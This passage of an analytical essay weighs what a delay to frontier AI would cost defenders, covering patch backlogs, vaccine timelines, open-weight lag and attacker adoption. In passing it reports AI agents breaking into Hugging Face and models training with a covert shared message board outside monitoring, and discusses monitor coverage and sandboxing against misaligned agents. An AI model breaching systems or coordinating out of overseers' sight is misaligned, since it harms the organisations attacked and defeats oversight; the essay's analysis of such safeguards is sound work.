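Sistany draws two conclusions from this. The weaker one, which the 2025 patching records support, is that easier repair has not yet made up for easier discovery. The stronger one is that it cannot do so while the bottleneck is something other than writing patches. Sistany acknowledges that this stronger claim fails if writing patches turns out to take most of the effort. A breakdown of staff hours per fix, from a range of vendors and customers, could settle the question. The person-week in Zhang and colleagues' test supports Sistany's claim, but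 it is a single case, and the researchers may have checked more thoroughly than a busy maintainer would.

Even if Sistany is right about which steps take the most effort, premise 3 could be wrong, because AI might do those steps too. Adapting a fix to an older version is largely a programming task. An open-source agent called PortGPT does this for the Linux kernel, and Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers merged every adapted fix submitted from it. Sistany says that adapting fixes and predicting what a change will break are both tractable problems, and that both get far less research than writing patches. The argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of current research than as a claim about what AI can't do.

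Finished patches also seem to help overworked maintainers. Patch the Planet is a programme that OpenAI founded with the security company Trail of Bits. By November 2026, 24% of the flaws it reported had been fixed, but maintainers had merged 69% of the patches it offered. However, the programme may have written patches mainly for the easier flaws.

Better repair tools could also make the remaining work harder. If agents clear the simple flaws first, the backlog will increasingly consist of mistakes in a program's basic design. Sistany expects these to be generally more valuable to attackers than simple flaws, with exceptions such as memory errors in code that reads untrusted files. A vendor could therefore fix a larger share of the flaws it finds every year and still leave the most dangerous ones unfixed.

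The gap between writing code and delivering it also appears outside security. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity far more than it increased software releases. One would expect this if reviewing, testing and deciding what to ship had become the bottleneck. But coding activity is an imperfect measure of useful work, since a programmer with an AI tool may write more code for the same result.

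### Installing the patch

Even a correct patch can break something else on a customer's system. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of tools that automatically propose security updates for the outside components a program uses. Projects accepted 65% of the proposals, and 3% broke the build, meaning the program could no longer be assembled. At a 3% risk per update, a project that takes 50 such updates a year has a 78% chance of at least one breakage. A tool that could identify the few risky updates would be enough to avoid most of these breakages.

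An AI agent could copy the customer's system, install the update there, run the usual work and report what had changed. OpenAI tried something like this on its own services and found that setting up the copies became a constraint. Dependencies were missing and configurations differed, so at first it was hard to tell whether a flaw did not exist or the test had not run properly. OpenAI started with a few services it could run repeatedly. Copying a hospital's scanner or a factory's production line would be much harder.

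OpenAI also found that some patches it had merged into its code were not running on its machines. Installation was still a separate problem, even though the company wrote the software, had some of the best models in the world and had assigned more than 250 people to the effort.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, sees the greatest promise for AI in small organisations. In Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he uses the term "schlep factor" for the tedious work of keeping software up to date and correctly configured. Hospitals and city halls often can't afford full-time staff for this, let alone people to watch the network at night. Barak expects AI agents to give even a small charity the equivalent of a round-the-clock security team, and so to help defenders more than attackers in the end, though he allows that attackers may adopt the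 technology sooner.

This directly challenges premise 3. An agent could install patches that are waiting because nobody has time to install them, and a town with no security staff has no expert whose habits need to change. But Barak's case is still a forecast. Lbath and colleagues found that most defences built on language models had been measured only in vendors' reports and on benchmarks. They did find real-world data for automatic updates, which need no AI. In Nappa and colleagues' study of desktop programs, silent updates reached half the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. Agents would help most where silent updates won't work.

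More radically, customers could patch software themselves instead of waiting for vendors. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security by Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, describes a "self-healing network" in which an organisation's own agents find and patch flaws in the software it has bought. This would create thousands of slightly different versions of the same product, and the essay leaves open whether they would work together and who would be liable when one failed. It presents all of this as speculation.

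### Rewriting old code

Some flaws never need a patch because the programming language prevents them. In C and C++, a program can read or write outside the memory set aside for its data, and an attacker can often use such a mistake to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors, many before the program runs. In Android, memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, according to figures that Lbath and colleagues collected.

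That decline started well before AI could write reliable code, and Lbath and colleagues note that the strong evidence for memory-safe languages concerns new code. Making old C code safe is harder, and so far language models have translated C programs of at most a few thousand lines into safe Rust. Wireshark, one of the projects in DARPA's contest, has 4.9 million lines.

In July 2026 the developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, completed a port to Rust on a far larger scale. Bun was written mainly in Zig, a newer language than C, by a team that knew the code well. The port is therefore better evidence of what an active project can do than of whether a 30-year-old library can be ported after its authors have left. Completing the port also doesn't show how many vulnerabilities it removed.

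Translated code has to be checked again, since it must behave like the old version in every way that users rely on. Mathematical proof can help. One vendor reports using language models to prove that 239 entry points in 123 code libraries cannot crash, but only for inputs up to a certain size. Lbath and colleagues also cite a benchmark on which models were weak at writing code, a specification of what it should do, and a proof that the two agree.

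If AI could translate large programs reliably, it would relieve the downstream stages more than writing patches faster would. Users would have to install the new version only once, and a whole class of later flaws would need no triage, patch or maintenance window. Existing models have done this only on a small scale, so a delay in AI progress might well hold it back.

### Designing and testing medicines

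In medicine, AI's longest track record is in designing drug candidates. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues counted the AI-discovered molecules that had finished trials by the end of 2023. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, four of ten succeeded, which is about average. Ten molecules are too few to support a firm conclusion, and they came from older methods. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a well-designed molecule will treat the disease, because that depends on how well researchers understand the disease.

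Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expects AI to change this by producing many more candidates, including some for diseases that nobody can treat today. He also expects these drugs to be safer and more effective. As with vaccines, a more effective drug needs a smaller trial. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial that compares two groups needs about 16/d² people in each, where d is the difference the drug makes divided by the normal spread between patients. Doubling d from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the number of people needed per group from 256 to 64, but it doesn't shorten the wait for side effects.

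Amodei also lists steps that AI simulation or analysis might replace. AI could predict whether a drug is toxic, which would avoid tests in several animal species, and choose doses more accurately, so that a trial could test fewer of them. Researchers could also recruit fewer volunteers by comparing treated patients with a control group assembled from existing data. This would work better for a familiar disease than for a new epidemic, for which few records exist.

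Replacing animal tests would speed up vaccine development only modestly. On Pronker and colleagues' averages, even removing all the laboratory and animal work would make it just 1.16 times as fast.

Recruitment is a more promising target, because hospitals often have suitable patients whom nobody has matched to a trial. In *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a system that compares patients' notes with each trial's entry criteria. It cut staff screening time by about 43% in a small test, but a trial would finish earlier only if screening was holding up enrolment.

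Regulators have begun to use AI too. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, a language-model assistant, for tasks such as summarising side effects and reviewing trial plans. One official said an earlier pilot had let him do in minutes what used to take three days. A month later, CNN reported that employees had complained that Elsa sometimes cited studies that did not exist. If reviewers have to check every reference, they lose much of the time saved. Neither account shows whether the agency now approves anything sooner.

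### Why Amodei also asks for reform

Amodei does not expect better AI to fix the approval system by itself. He says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the FDA's or the European regulator's process, and writes that without reform AI "will simply jam or overload this system". On this view, faster invention would make premise 2 more true. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need to accept a simulation in place of an experiment, so that they can adopt such methods as soon as they work. He also wants faster approval routes for treatments with unusually large benefits, and suggests that these reforms may help biodefence.

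His argument is a prediction, and it comes from the head of a company that sells AI. It also combines two requirements. A regulator can't accept a toxicity model that is inaccurate, and an accurate model saves no time if the rules still require the animal test. At a stage like this, delaying frontier AI does no harm while the rules are the obstacle. The delay begins to matter once an agency has agreed to accept the method and researchers are waiting for a model good enough to pass.

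### AI tools need adopting too

An AI agent that installs patches helps only the organisations that have adopted it. In autumn 2023, fewer than one in 25 firms in the US Census Bureau's business survey said they used AI. The share has grown since then, but most firms still don't use it. Letting AI change a running system is also a much bigger step than using it to draft letters.

Suppose an organisation with a patching agent takes five days to install a fix and one without takes 60. If 20% of organisations have the agent, the average is 49 days, and it falls to 16 only when 80% have it. The early improvement would be even smaller if the first adopters were well-staffed organisations that already patched quickly.

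According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, OpenAI advises organisations to adopt such tools in stages, beginning with scans that can't change anything and then letting agents take limited actions, while people stay in charge of decisions with serious consequences. This is sensible, because an agent that can patch every computer in a hospital could also break them all, and an attacker might trick it with instructions hidden in a file. But staged adoption requires somebody to supervise the agent, and the organisations in Barak's example have nobody who can.

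Open-source projects face a similar obstacle. The teams in DARPA's contest have made their systems public, but they built them for large rented clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge. Zhang and colleagues point out that a lone developer needs a tool that runs cheaply on one machine, and that projects will need time to fit it into their workflow.

Unlike an ordinary patch, the agent has to be adopted only once, and every later fix then arrives faster. An organisation may not even have to make that choice if the company that hosts its email or manages its computers runs the agent for it. Barak suggests that protecting many different systems might partly come down to protecting one AI layer that they share. That would repeat what browser makers did for encryption. However, a single successful attack on the shared layer could then reach everyone who relied on it.

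### Which of these gains need a better model

Ordinary engineering problems did much to hold back the systems in DARPA's final. Some appear to have run out of disk space, and one team's system stopped for good when its main computer ran out of memory. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only standard techniques would have finished in the top three. OpenAI describes similar problems in its own clean-up, where it had to work out which team owned each service, merge the 37% of findings that were duplicates and build test environments. Defenders could do all of this engineering with the models they already have.

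Newer models may be little better at writing routine patches. On a benchmark that Lbath and colleagues cite, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80% of a set of real flaws, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81% to 84%. A stricter check might have shown a larger gap, since Shen and colleagues found that lenient checks accept many wrong patches.

But 67 of the 213 tasks in PatchBench were too hard for any of the 11 agents. Performance levelled off well before the agents had used five times the normal budget, so spending more on the same agents is unlikely to help. A better model might help, and so might better tools around existing models. The more accurate systems in DARPA's contest used models that are now old, but they tended to test each patch against several crashing inputs, search for new crashes afterwards or have a model criticise the result.

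Premise 3 is probably wrong that AI can do little for routine patching, backporting or a small town's neglected servers. But most of that help seems to need time, money and integration more than a new model, so a delay would not take it away. A delay could do real harm to large translations from C, repairs to a program's basic design and the search for treatments for poorly understood diseases, because nobody has yet shown that current models can manage them.

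If today's models do clear the bottlenecks downstream, discovery becomes the limit again. The invented team has a backlog of 4,000 findings, and 300 more arrive each month. If existing AI tools raised its output from 100 fixes a month to 500, it would clear the backlog in 20 months. Until then, a delay that kept new findings at 300 a month instead of 600 would not change the number of fixes. Afterwards, the delay would mean 200 fewer fixes a month, because the team could make 500 but would have only 300 flaws to work on.

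## How delay affects attackers

Attackers use AI too, so a delay to frontier models can hold back attacks as well as defences. The net effect is a subtraction:

net cost of delay = harm defenders would have prevented with the newer models − extra harm attackers would have done with them

Suppose a year of newer models would let attackers carry out 50 more break-ins and let defenders prevent 20. Delaying the models by a year for both sides would then mean 30 fewer break-ins. If attackers got equally good models elsewhere, the delay would hold back only defenders, and there would be 20 more break-ins than without it.

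The first three premises concern only the 20. If slow downstream stages keep that number small and attackers face no comparable stages, defenders lose little from delay and end up better off, so the bottleneck becomes a reason to delay.

### When defenders need a fixed time to respond

Suppose attackers get each new attack ability six months after it first appears in a frontier model, and defenders finish adapting to it 18 months after it appears. Defenders are then exposed to each ability for 12 months. If a new ability appears every six months, defenders are exposed to two at any time, by Little's law. If one appears every three months, they are exposed to four.

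This depends on defenders still taking 18 months. If faster progress also cut their time to nine months and the attackers' wait to three, each exposure would last six months, and only two would be open at once. If AI can't speed up the downstream stages (premise 3), defenders lose little from a delay, and faster progress also leaves them open to more attacks at once.

A single one-year delay would not by itself shorten these exposures. Each would still last 12 months but start a year later. The delay helps if defenders can start work before the new ability appears. A company can turn on automatic updates, or separate its factory machines from its office network, without knowing what the next model will do. If that work takes 18 months and the company starts a year early, it finishes six months after attackers get the ability instead of 18.

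A limit on fixing flaws has a similar effect. Let attackers and defenders each find a share p of a program's flaws, independently of each other, and let defenders fix a share f of those they find. Attackers can then use p × (1 − f × p) of all the flaws:

| Share each side finds | Usable if defenders fix all they find | Usable if they fix a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 44% |
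| 90% | 9% | 70% |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, better search helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, after which it helps defenders. If defenders fix less than half of what they find, better search helps attackers throughout. Maintainers had fixed about a quarter of the flaws that Patch the Planet reported to them. A large vendor scanning its own code is probably closer to the middle column. Better AI could also raise the share of flaws that defenders fix, which would move volunteers' projects towards that column.

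### How long the adaptation buffer lasts

Toner thinks that trying to stop dangerous abilities from ever spreading would be ineffective and invasive. She would rather use the adaptation buffer, the time before a frontier ability becomes widely available, to prepare for its spread. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, which only a few very large computing clusters can reach, from policies aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Restrictions on a fixed ability would have to cover more and more people as that ability became cheaper.

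She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases, and researchers can forecast dangerous abilities earlier so that defenders start sooner. Much of the work she has in mind, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure or stockpiling protective equipment, needs no frontier model.

Open-weight models give a rough measure of the buffer's length, because their developers can't monitor or withdraw them once people have downloaded them. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute paired each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network,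 it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of studies by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a combined index of cyber tests. Lbath and colleagues used both benchmarks and the dates when AI agents first found flaws in real software without human help. Lyptus Research, whose results The Decoder reports, measured how long a task a model can complete, in terms of the time a human expert would need. The estimates are:

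| Source | What it measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 |
| Lyptus Research | Length of offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Combined cyber index | 6–7 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Twelve security benchmarks | about 8 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Finding real flaws, most reports correct | about 10 |
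| Lbath and colleagues | Finding real flaws, with expert accuracy | about 14 |

Lbath and colleagues describe their figures for real software as upper bounds, because someone may have used an open-weight model this way before anyone documented it. AISI's estimate may also be slightly too long, because AISI did not try hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models. AISI's earlier estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months, so by its measure the buffer has shrunk.

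All these methods rely on abilities that open-weight models have already matched, and AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon these models will match a sudden jump. Claude Mythos Preview was such a jump. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. According to The Decoder, a joint test by CAISI and AISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

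In August, four months after Anthropic first gave partners access to Mythos, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. In a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 12% of 410 attempts on browser flaws, and Mythos in 14%. The buffer lasted about four months for this task, but this is only one kind of task.

### What defenders can finish in that time

A buffer of four to eight months is long enough to install most individual patches. In Moody's data, the median time from disclosure to installation was 87 days for exploited flaws and 107 days for others. But if an AI system finds a flaw at the start of the buffer, the vendor first has to release a patch, which took a median of 96 to 119 days for vendors in the Zero Day Initiative's records. Adding the two medians gives roughly six to seven and a half months, so a typical flaw would be fixed at about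 the time attackers got the same model. Some would take much longer, since about 9% of the instances in Qualys's records were still open after a year.

Larger changes take longer than the buffer allows. After Chrome switched on post-quantum encryption, it took well over a year to reach half of browser traffic. Moderna's vaccine took 342 days even with extraordinary funding, and other medical defences usually take many years. Nearly all the open-weight estimates come from cyber tests, so they can't be applied to biology. But if the buffer in biology also lasts months, only countermeasures that already exist when it begins are likely to be ready in time.

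Many defenders also don't have the new model during the buffer. Only Glasswing partners could use Mythos from April, so other defenders had to prepare with older tools. Some people tell Toner that frontier models can always defend against the weaker models that attackers have. She thinks this can work to some extent, but only as one part of the preparation.

Toner does not claim that the buffer will be long enough. She writes that she doesn't particularly like our chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. This is close to the fixed-lag argument, in which exposures accumulate because each begins before the last has ended. A general slowdown in AI progress would spread out the exposures, even if the buffer for each ability stayed the same length.

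### When only some developers slow down

The case for delay is much weaker if attackers can use models from developers who don't pause. Suppose a six-month pause by US companies delays the next ability by six months in frontier models but by only two in open-weight models. If defenders would otherwise have had a seven-month buffer between the frontier model and its open-weight equivalent, they would now have three months.

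This is a realistic worry. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were improving their open-weight models at cyber tasks while some US companies slowed their releases over security risks. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, and the model scored 84.5% on a benchmark of known flaws, ahead of two leading US models. Users also switch quickly. In June, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 worldwide after the US government blocked foreign access to it. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* described how the suspension could help Chinese rivals.

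How much followers would slow down depends on how much they learn from the leaders. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Graphistry who suspected that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of two US models, a technique called distillation. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and nobody has proved the claim. If it is true, a pause in the United States would leave Z.ai with less to copy. However, Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise on cyber tasks in controlled environments, which doesn't require access to a better model.

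In a partial pause, defenders can still use the same open-weight models as attackers. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the safeguards on Anthropic's models stopped Hugging Face from using them to analyse the attack, so it turned to Chinese open-weight models. Defenders would mainly lose their head start in a partial pause. Glasswing partners searched their own code with Mythos for months before anyone could download a comparable model, and they would have had no such lead if the first such model had been open to everyone.

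### Whether attacks are getting faster

If AI were already helping attackers more than defenders, attacks might start sooner after a flaw becomes public. Two sets of figures seem to disagree about whether this is happening. Lbath and colleagues cite Mandiant's figures for the mean time from a patch's release to the first observed attack: 63 days in 2018–19, 5 days in 2023 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch on average.

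Lbath and colleagues measured the time from a flaw's CVE record to its listing in CISA's KEV catalogue. The median was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. In each year, CISA listed 24% to 30% of these flaws on or before the day of the CVE record.

Both figures can be right, partly because one is a mean and the other a median. If attackers first use seven of ten flaws five days after the patch and the other three 35 days before it, the mean time from patch to first attack is −7 days, but the median is 5 days and 30% of the flaws were exploited before the patch. If the attacks on those three flaws had gone unnoticed for twice as long, starting 70 days before the patch, the mean would fall to −17.5 days and the median would not change.

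The two measures also start and end at different events. A vendor may release a patch before or after the CVE record appears, and CISA lists a flaw only once it has reliable evidence of an attack, which may be some time after the attack began. Lbath and colleagues counted only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the record, so their median leaves out the slowest attacks.

Most of the decline in Mandiant's time-to-exploit figure happened by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't have caused that part. The further drop to −7 days could come from a modest rise in zero-days, or from attackers using them for longer before discovery, so it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was turning patches into attacks faster.

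Other evidence also shows little sign of acceleration. Public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the CVE record in 2026, later than the one or two days typical of 2020 to 2025. Digital Today reports that attackers targeted Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after a flaw was disclosed, and a program called Marimo in less than ten hours. These are single cases and could have happened without AI.

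Demonstrations show that much faster attacks are possible. Anthropic found that Mythos could turn somewhat under half of a set of recent browser and operating-system patches into working attacks, and that its public models could do some of this with their safeguards off. Epoch AI later showed that GLM-5.3 could also attack a browser using fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. But Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of real intrusions to AI agents. They suggest that defenders may be coping with the larger number of flaws, or that attackers may not yet be using AI at scale or in ways that the catalogues capture. The records can't show which explanation is right.

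The KEV figures also cover only flaws published through mid-July 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. If most attackers were waiting for an open-weight model of that quality, its effect could not have appeared in them yet.

Where organisations are slow to install patches, even much faster attacks would add little to their exposure. An organisation that patches 87 days after disclosure is exposed for 82 days if attacks begin on day 5, and for 87 days, only 6% longer, if they begin on day 0. AI could do more damage by letting attackers exploit more flaws than by speeding them up, though Mosk found no clear rise in the number exploited in the Glasswing firms' products.

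### Attackers' own adoption lags

Attackers also have to learn new tools and fit them into their work. In *Tipping the Scales*, Withers (2025) points out that sophisticated cyberattacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. An attacker has to choose targets, break in and keep access until it is useful. Withers thinks this helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Human labour is the bottleneck for such attackers, and he expects AI to have its largest effect when it can automate the last and hardest steps. Delaying that point would hold back attacks that current models can't carry out alone.

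In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes cybercrime as a market in which separate groups sell access to victims, handle payments and supply hacking tools. He argues that no single task limits most of this market, but that AI agents running on criminals' own computers could help with many tasks at once. Cost is unlikely to stop criminals from using such agents. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models.

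Attackers can also tolerate more failure. A criminal whose agent fails nine times in ten can try another victim, but a hospital can't use an agent that breaks one update in ten. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that favour attackers, including defenders' need for reliability and their greater bureaucracy, and nine that favour defenders, including the time that attacks take. It concludes that no single answer covers the whole field. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open releases, as saying that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos asserts this without a measurement, and nobody seems to have plotted an adoption curve for attackers.

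An adoption curve for attackers would be easy to misread, because a defence protects only those who have adopted it, while the first few criminal groups to adopt a good tool can attack thousands of organisations. Defenders could therefore be too late even if the average attacker adopted new tools as slowly as the average hospital.

During a delay, attackers could still get more out of the models they have. In the Lyptus study, one model could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) and 10.5 hours with ten million. Both sides could gain this way, but attackers can concentrate their spending on a few targets while defenders have to cover everything they own. Withers notes that the price of a given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year. If that continued during a delay, defenders could afford to scan far more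 of their software with a model they can now use only on the most important parts.

In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer expects attackers to gain at first, because defenders adopt AI late, and defenders to gain in the long run. He argues that AI is good at spotting patterns, which defenders need, and poor at deception, which the most ambitious attackers need. OpenAI's agents took 17,600 actions in four days at Hugging Face, and that volume helped expose them. But the agents still got in, and a criminal who steals data within hours may not mind being detected on the fourth day.

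If Maschmeyer is right, a delay would help organisations that used it to adopt existing AI tools, because this would shorten the period in which attackers have the advantage. Those that only waited would be just as far behind when the next model arrived.

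## What a delay would cost defenders, case by case

Suppose that every new frontier model, in every country, arrives one year later than it otherwise would. The loss to defenders depends on whether the slow stage is a lag or a capacity limit, how long any backlog lasts, and whether the danger also comes later. Four cases give different answers:

| Case | What slows protection | Backlog of a year or more? | Would the danger come later too? |
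|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to volunteers | Capacity | Yes, nearly four years | Partly |
| A browser that updates itself | A lag of weeks | None known | Partly |
| A vaccine with no good candidate | A lag of a decade or more | No | Not for natural disease |
| Safeguards inside an AI developer | Mostly staff time | Probably | Mostly |

The costs below combine figures from the records with assumptions, and the results are very sensitive to the assumptions.

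### Flaws reported to volunteers

In November 2026, open-source maintainers had 4,458 unfixed reports from Anthropic and were fixing about 100 a month. At that rate, they would fix about 1,200 in a year with or without a new model.

The serious flaws in the backlog alone amount to slightly more than a year's worth of fixes. In May, 1,282 confirmed flaws rated high or critical were waiting either for a patch or for Anthropic to report them.

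A newer model might still find a few flaws that are far more dangerous than those in the backlog. If it found 60 in the year and maintainers fixed them first, with each fix preventing m times as much harm as a backlog fix, the year's work would be worth 1,140 + 60m backlog fixes without the delay and 1,200 with it. The loss from the delay would be about 5% if m is 2 and 31% if m is 10.

Both figures are probably too high for a worldwide delay, because attackers would not have the newer model either and would find fewer of those 60 flaws. The estimate leaves out any help the newer model would give with fixing flaws, but existing models seem to do nearly as well on routine patches.

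### A browser that updates itself

Google's Chrome team recently took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws found by AI, and even in 2009 Chrome updates reached nearly all users within three weeks. So a fix reaches users five to seven weeks after the flaw is reported, plus any wait for the next release. Because there is no long queue of flaws waiting to be fixed, a one-year delay in finding a flaw would delay its fix by about a year.

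These estimates assume that the next model would find 250 flaws in Firefox that current models miss, about as many as Mythos found there, and that the delay leaves all of them unfixed for an extra year. The flaws do harm only if an attacker finds them in that time. At RAND's old rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, attackers would find about 14. If searching with similar AI models raised the rate to 20%, they would find 50. If some developer ignored the delay and attackers used its model to find half of the flaws, the number would be 125.

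Attackers don't exploit every flaw they find, so these figures are upper limits on how many they would use. But even 14 would be a lot, since the 13 Glasswing firms that Mosk studied had only about four exploited zero-days a month in total.

Defenders briefly experienced such a loss in 2026, when Anthropic's Fable 5 was suspended. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. The suspension was harsher than a delay in development because it removed models that people were already using. Even so short a suspension could set back a browser maker that fixes flaws within weeks, but a volunteer with years of unread reports would hardly notice it.

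### A vaccine that nobody knows how to design

An "unprecedented" vaccine, such as one for HIV, takes about 12.5 years to test, and that wait is mainly a lag. If next year's frontier model would have supplied the missing design, delaying the model by a year also delays the vaccine by a year.

Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year. If a better vaccine would eventually prevent half of these deaths, and delaying frontier AI by a year has a 10% chance of delaying the vaccine by a year, the expected loss is about 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 50,000 deaths, nearly all of them more than a decade from now. The 10% is a guess, since nobody has shown that AI can solve this problem. At 1%, the expected loss is 5,000 deaths.

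The timetable would be shorter in a new epidemic. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took 340 days to go from finished design to emergency authorisation. If a new model could design a vaccine on the first day of an epidemic, and everything else went as fast as it did for Moderna, the first people would get it after about 11 months. With a one-year delay, they would get it after about 23 months, when the worst of the epidemic might be over.

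If the attack came in five years and developers had followed the ordinary timetable, neither vaccine would be ready, so the delay would make no difference. A worldwide delay might also postpone an attack by someone who needed a better model to make the pathogen, but it would not postpone the harm from tuberculosis.

### Safeguards inside an AI developer

The main safeguards against misaligned agents inside a company are programs that monitor the agents, sandboxes that cut them off from other systems, and limits on what they may access. The company runs the machines itself, so it can install these safeguards without the agreement of any regulator, customer or volunteer. Adoption would be instant here if having few parties involved were enough to make it so.

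However, OpenAI said in 2026 that it was still extending monitoring to all its tool-connected workloads, jobs in which a model can use tools such as a browser. The gaps delayed detection of at least one problem. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. It discovered this only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

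A shortage of staff on this work probably explains part of the lag. Mowshowitz quotes Yo Shavit of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, who thought only about 20 people out of more than 1,000 were working on the alignment and control projects he considered critical. Shavit said hiring could not close the gap fast enough, so OpenAI's leaders would have to move people from other work. Ideas were not the bottleneck, since he offered "hundreds" of project ideas to anyone who lacked one.

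La Nación reports that Anthropic has since reassigned more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The company also introduced an experimental 14-day wait between training each model and using it for research into the next one's capabilities. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists monitoring, sandboxing, data management and training environments among the weaknesses that Amodei wants companies to fix in the extra time. Much of this is ordinary engineering that doesn't need a better model.

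Suppose a company monitors 70% of its agents' work and raises that share by two percentage points a month. Its current monitor catches 80% of the harmful actions in the work it checks, and one based on a newer model would catch 90%. If the new model arrives now, both as agent and as monitor, the company catches 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% of the new agents' harmful actions. If it arrives in a year, coverage will have reached 94% and the company will catch 85%.

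The delay forces the company to watch its existing agents with the weaker monitor for another year. With average coverage of 82%, the share of their harmful actions it catches is about eight percentage points lower than it would be with the stronger monitor. That is probably a good trade, since existing agents should be able to do less damage than new ones. But the company gains nothing from the delay if it stops extending coverage during that year.

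Alignment research is harder to judge, because better models may speed it up. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in a serious way. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight". On this view, a delay now would still postpone models that are better research assistants, but researchers would have models worth studying in the meantime.

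### Using a new model to rank the backlog

The estimate for volunteers assumed that a newer model would only add findings, but the model could also pick out the most dangerous of the 4,458 flaws already waiting. If 5% of them, or 223, are truly dangerous, maintainers who chose at random would fix about 60 of those in a year, while those with a perfect ranking would fix all 223. A more capable model can therefore help even when maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

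A delay, though, deprives defenders only of the newer model's improvement over the best ranking available today. If an existing model placed 80% of the dangerous flaws among the first 1,200 and a newer one placed 90% there, the delay would leave 22 more of them unfixed at the end of the year. Maintainers also patch severe flaws more often than others already, rather than choosing at random.

The gap between models could be larger than in this example. A working attack is good evidence that a flaw is dangerous, and Mythos was far better than its predecessors at turning flaws into working attacks. If the next model made a similar jump, its ranking of flaws might help volunteers more than its new findings.

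### When adoption waits for an alarm

Institutions often buy a defence only after a shock, as the United States did with most of its mpox vaccine. AI companies have behaved similarly. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that OpenAI temporarily slowed its scaling, paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and tightened controls around its research environments after its own security incidents. If defenders act only when a new capability frightens them, delaying the capability also delays their response.

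If defenders prepare only in response to a new model, a one-year delay leaves them about as well off against attacks that need the new capability, because both the attacks and the preparations come a year later. But they lose a year of protection against older dangers. For example, a hospital that turns on automatic updates because of a frightening new model is also safer from ordinary criminals, and the delay would leave it without that protection for another year.

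The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says one possible harm of restraint is an "overhang", in which AI progress builds up and then reaches a civilisation that has not adapted to it. If companies kept improving their methods during the delay, the next model could be a larger jump than any before it, and defenders who had ignored small warnings would then face a very large one.

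The objection is strongest against a delay that begins before anybody is worried. After the attack on Hugging Face, many people had already decided to act, and a delay would give them time to finish what they had started.

### Wider use of existing models

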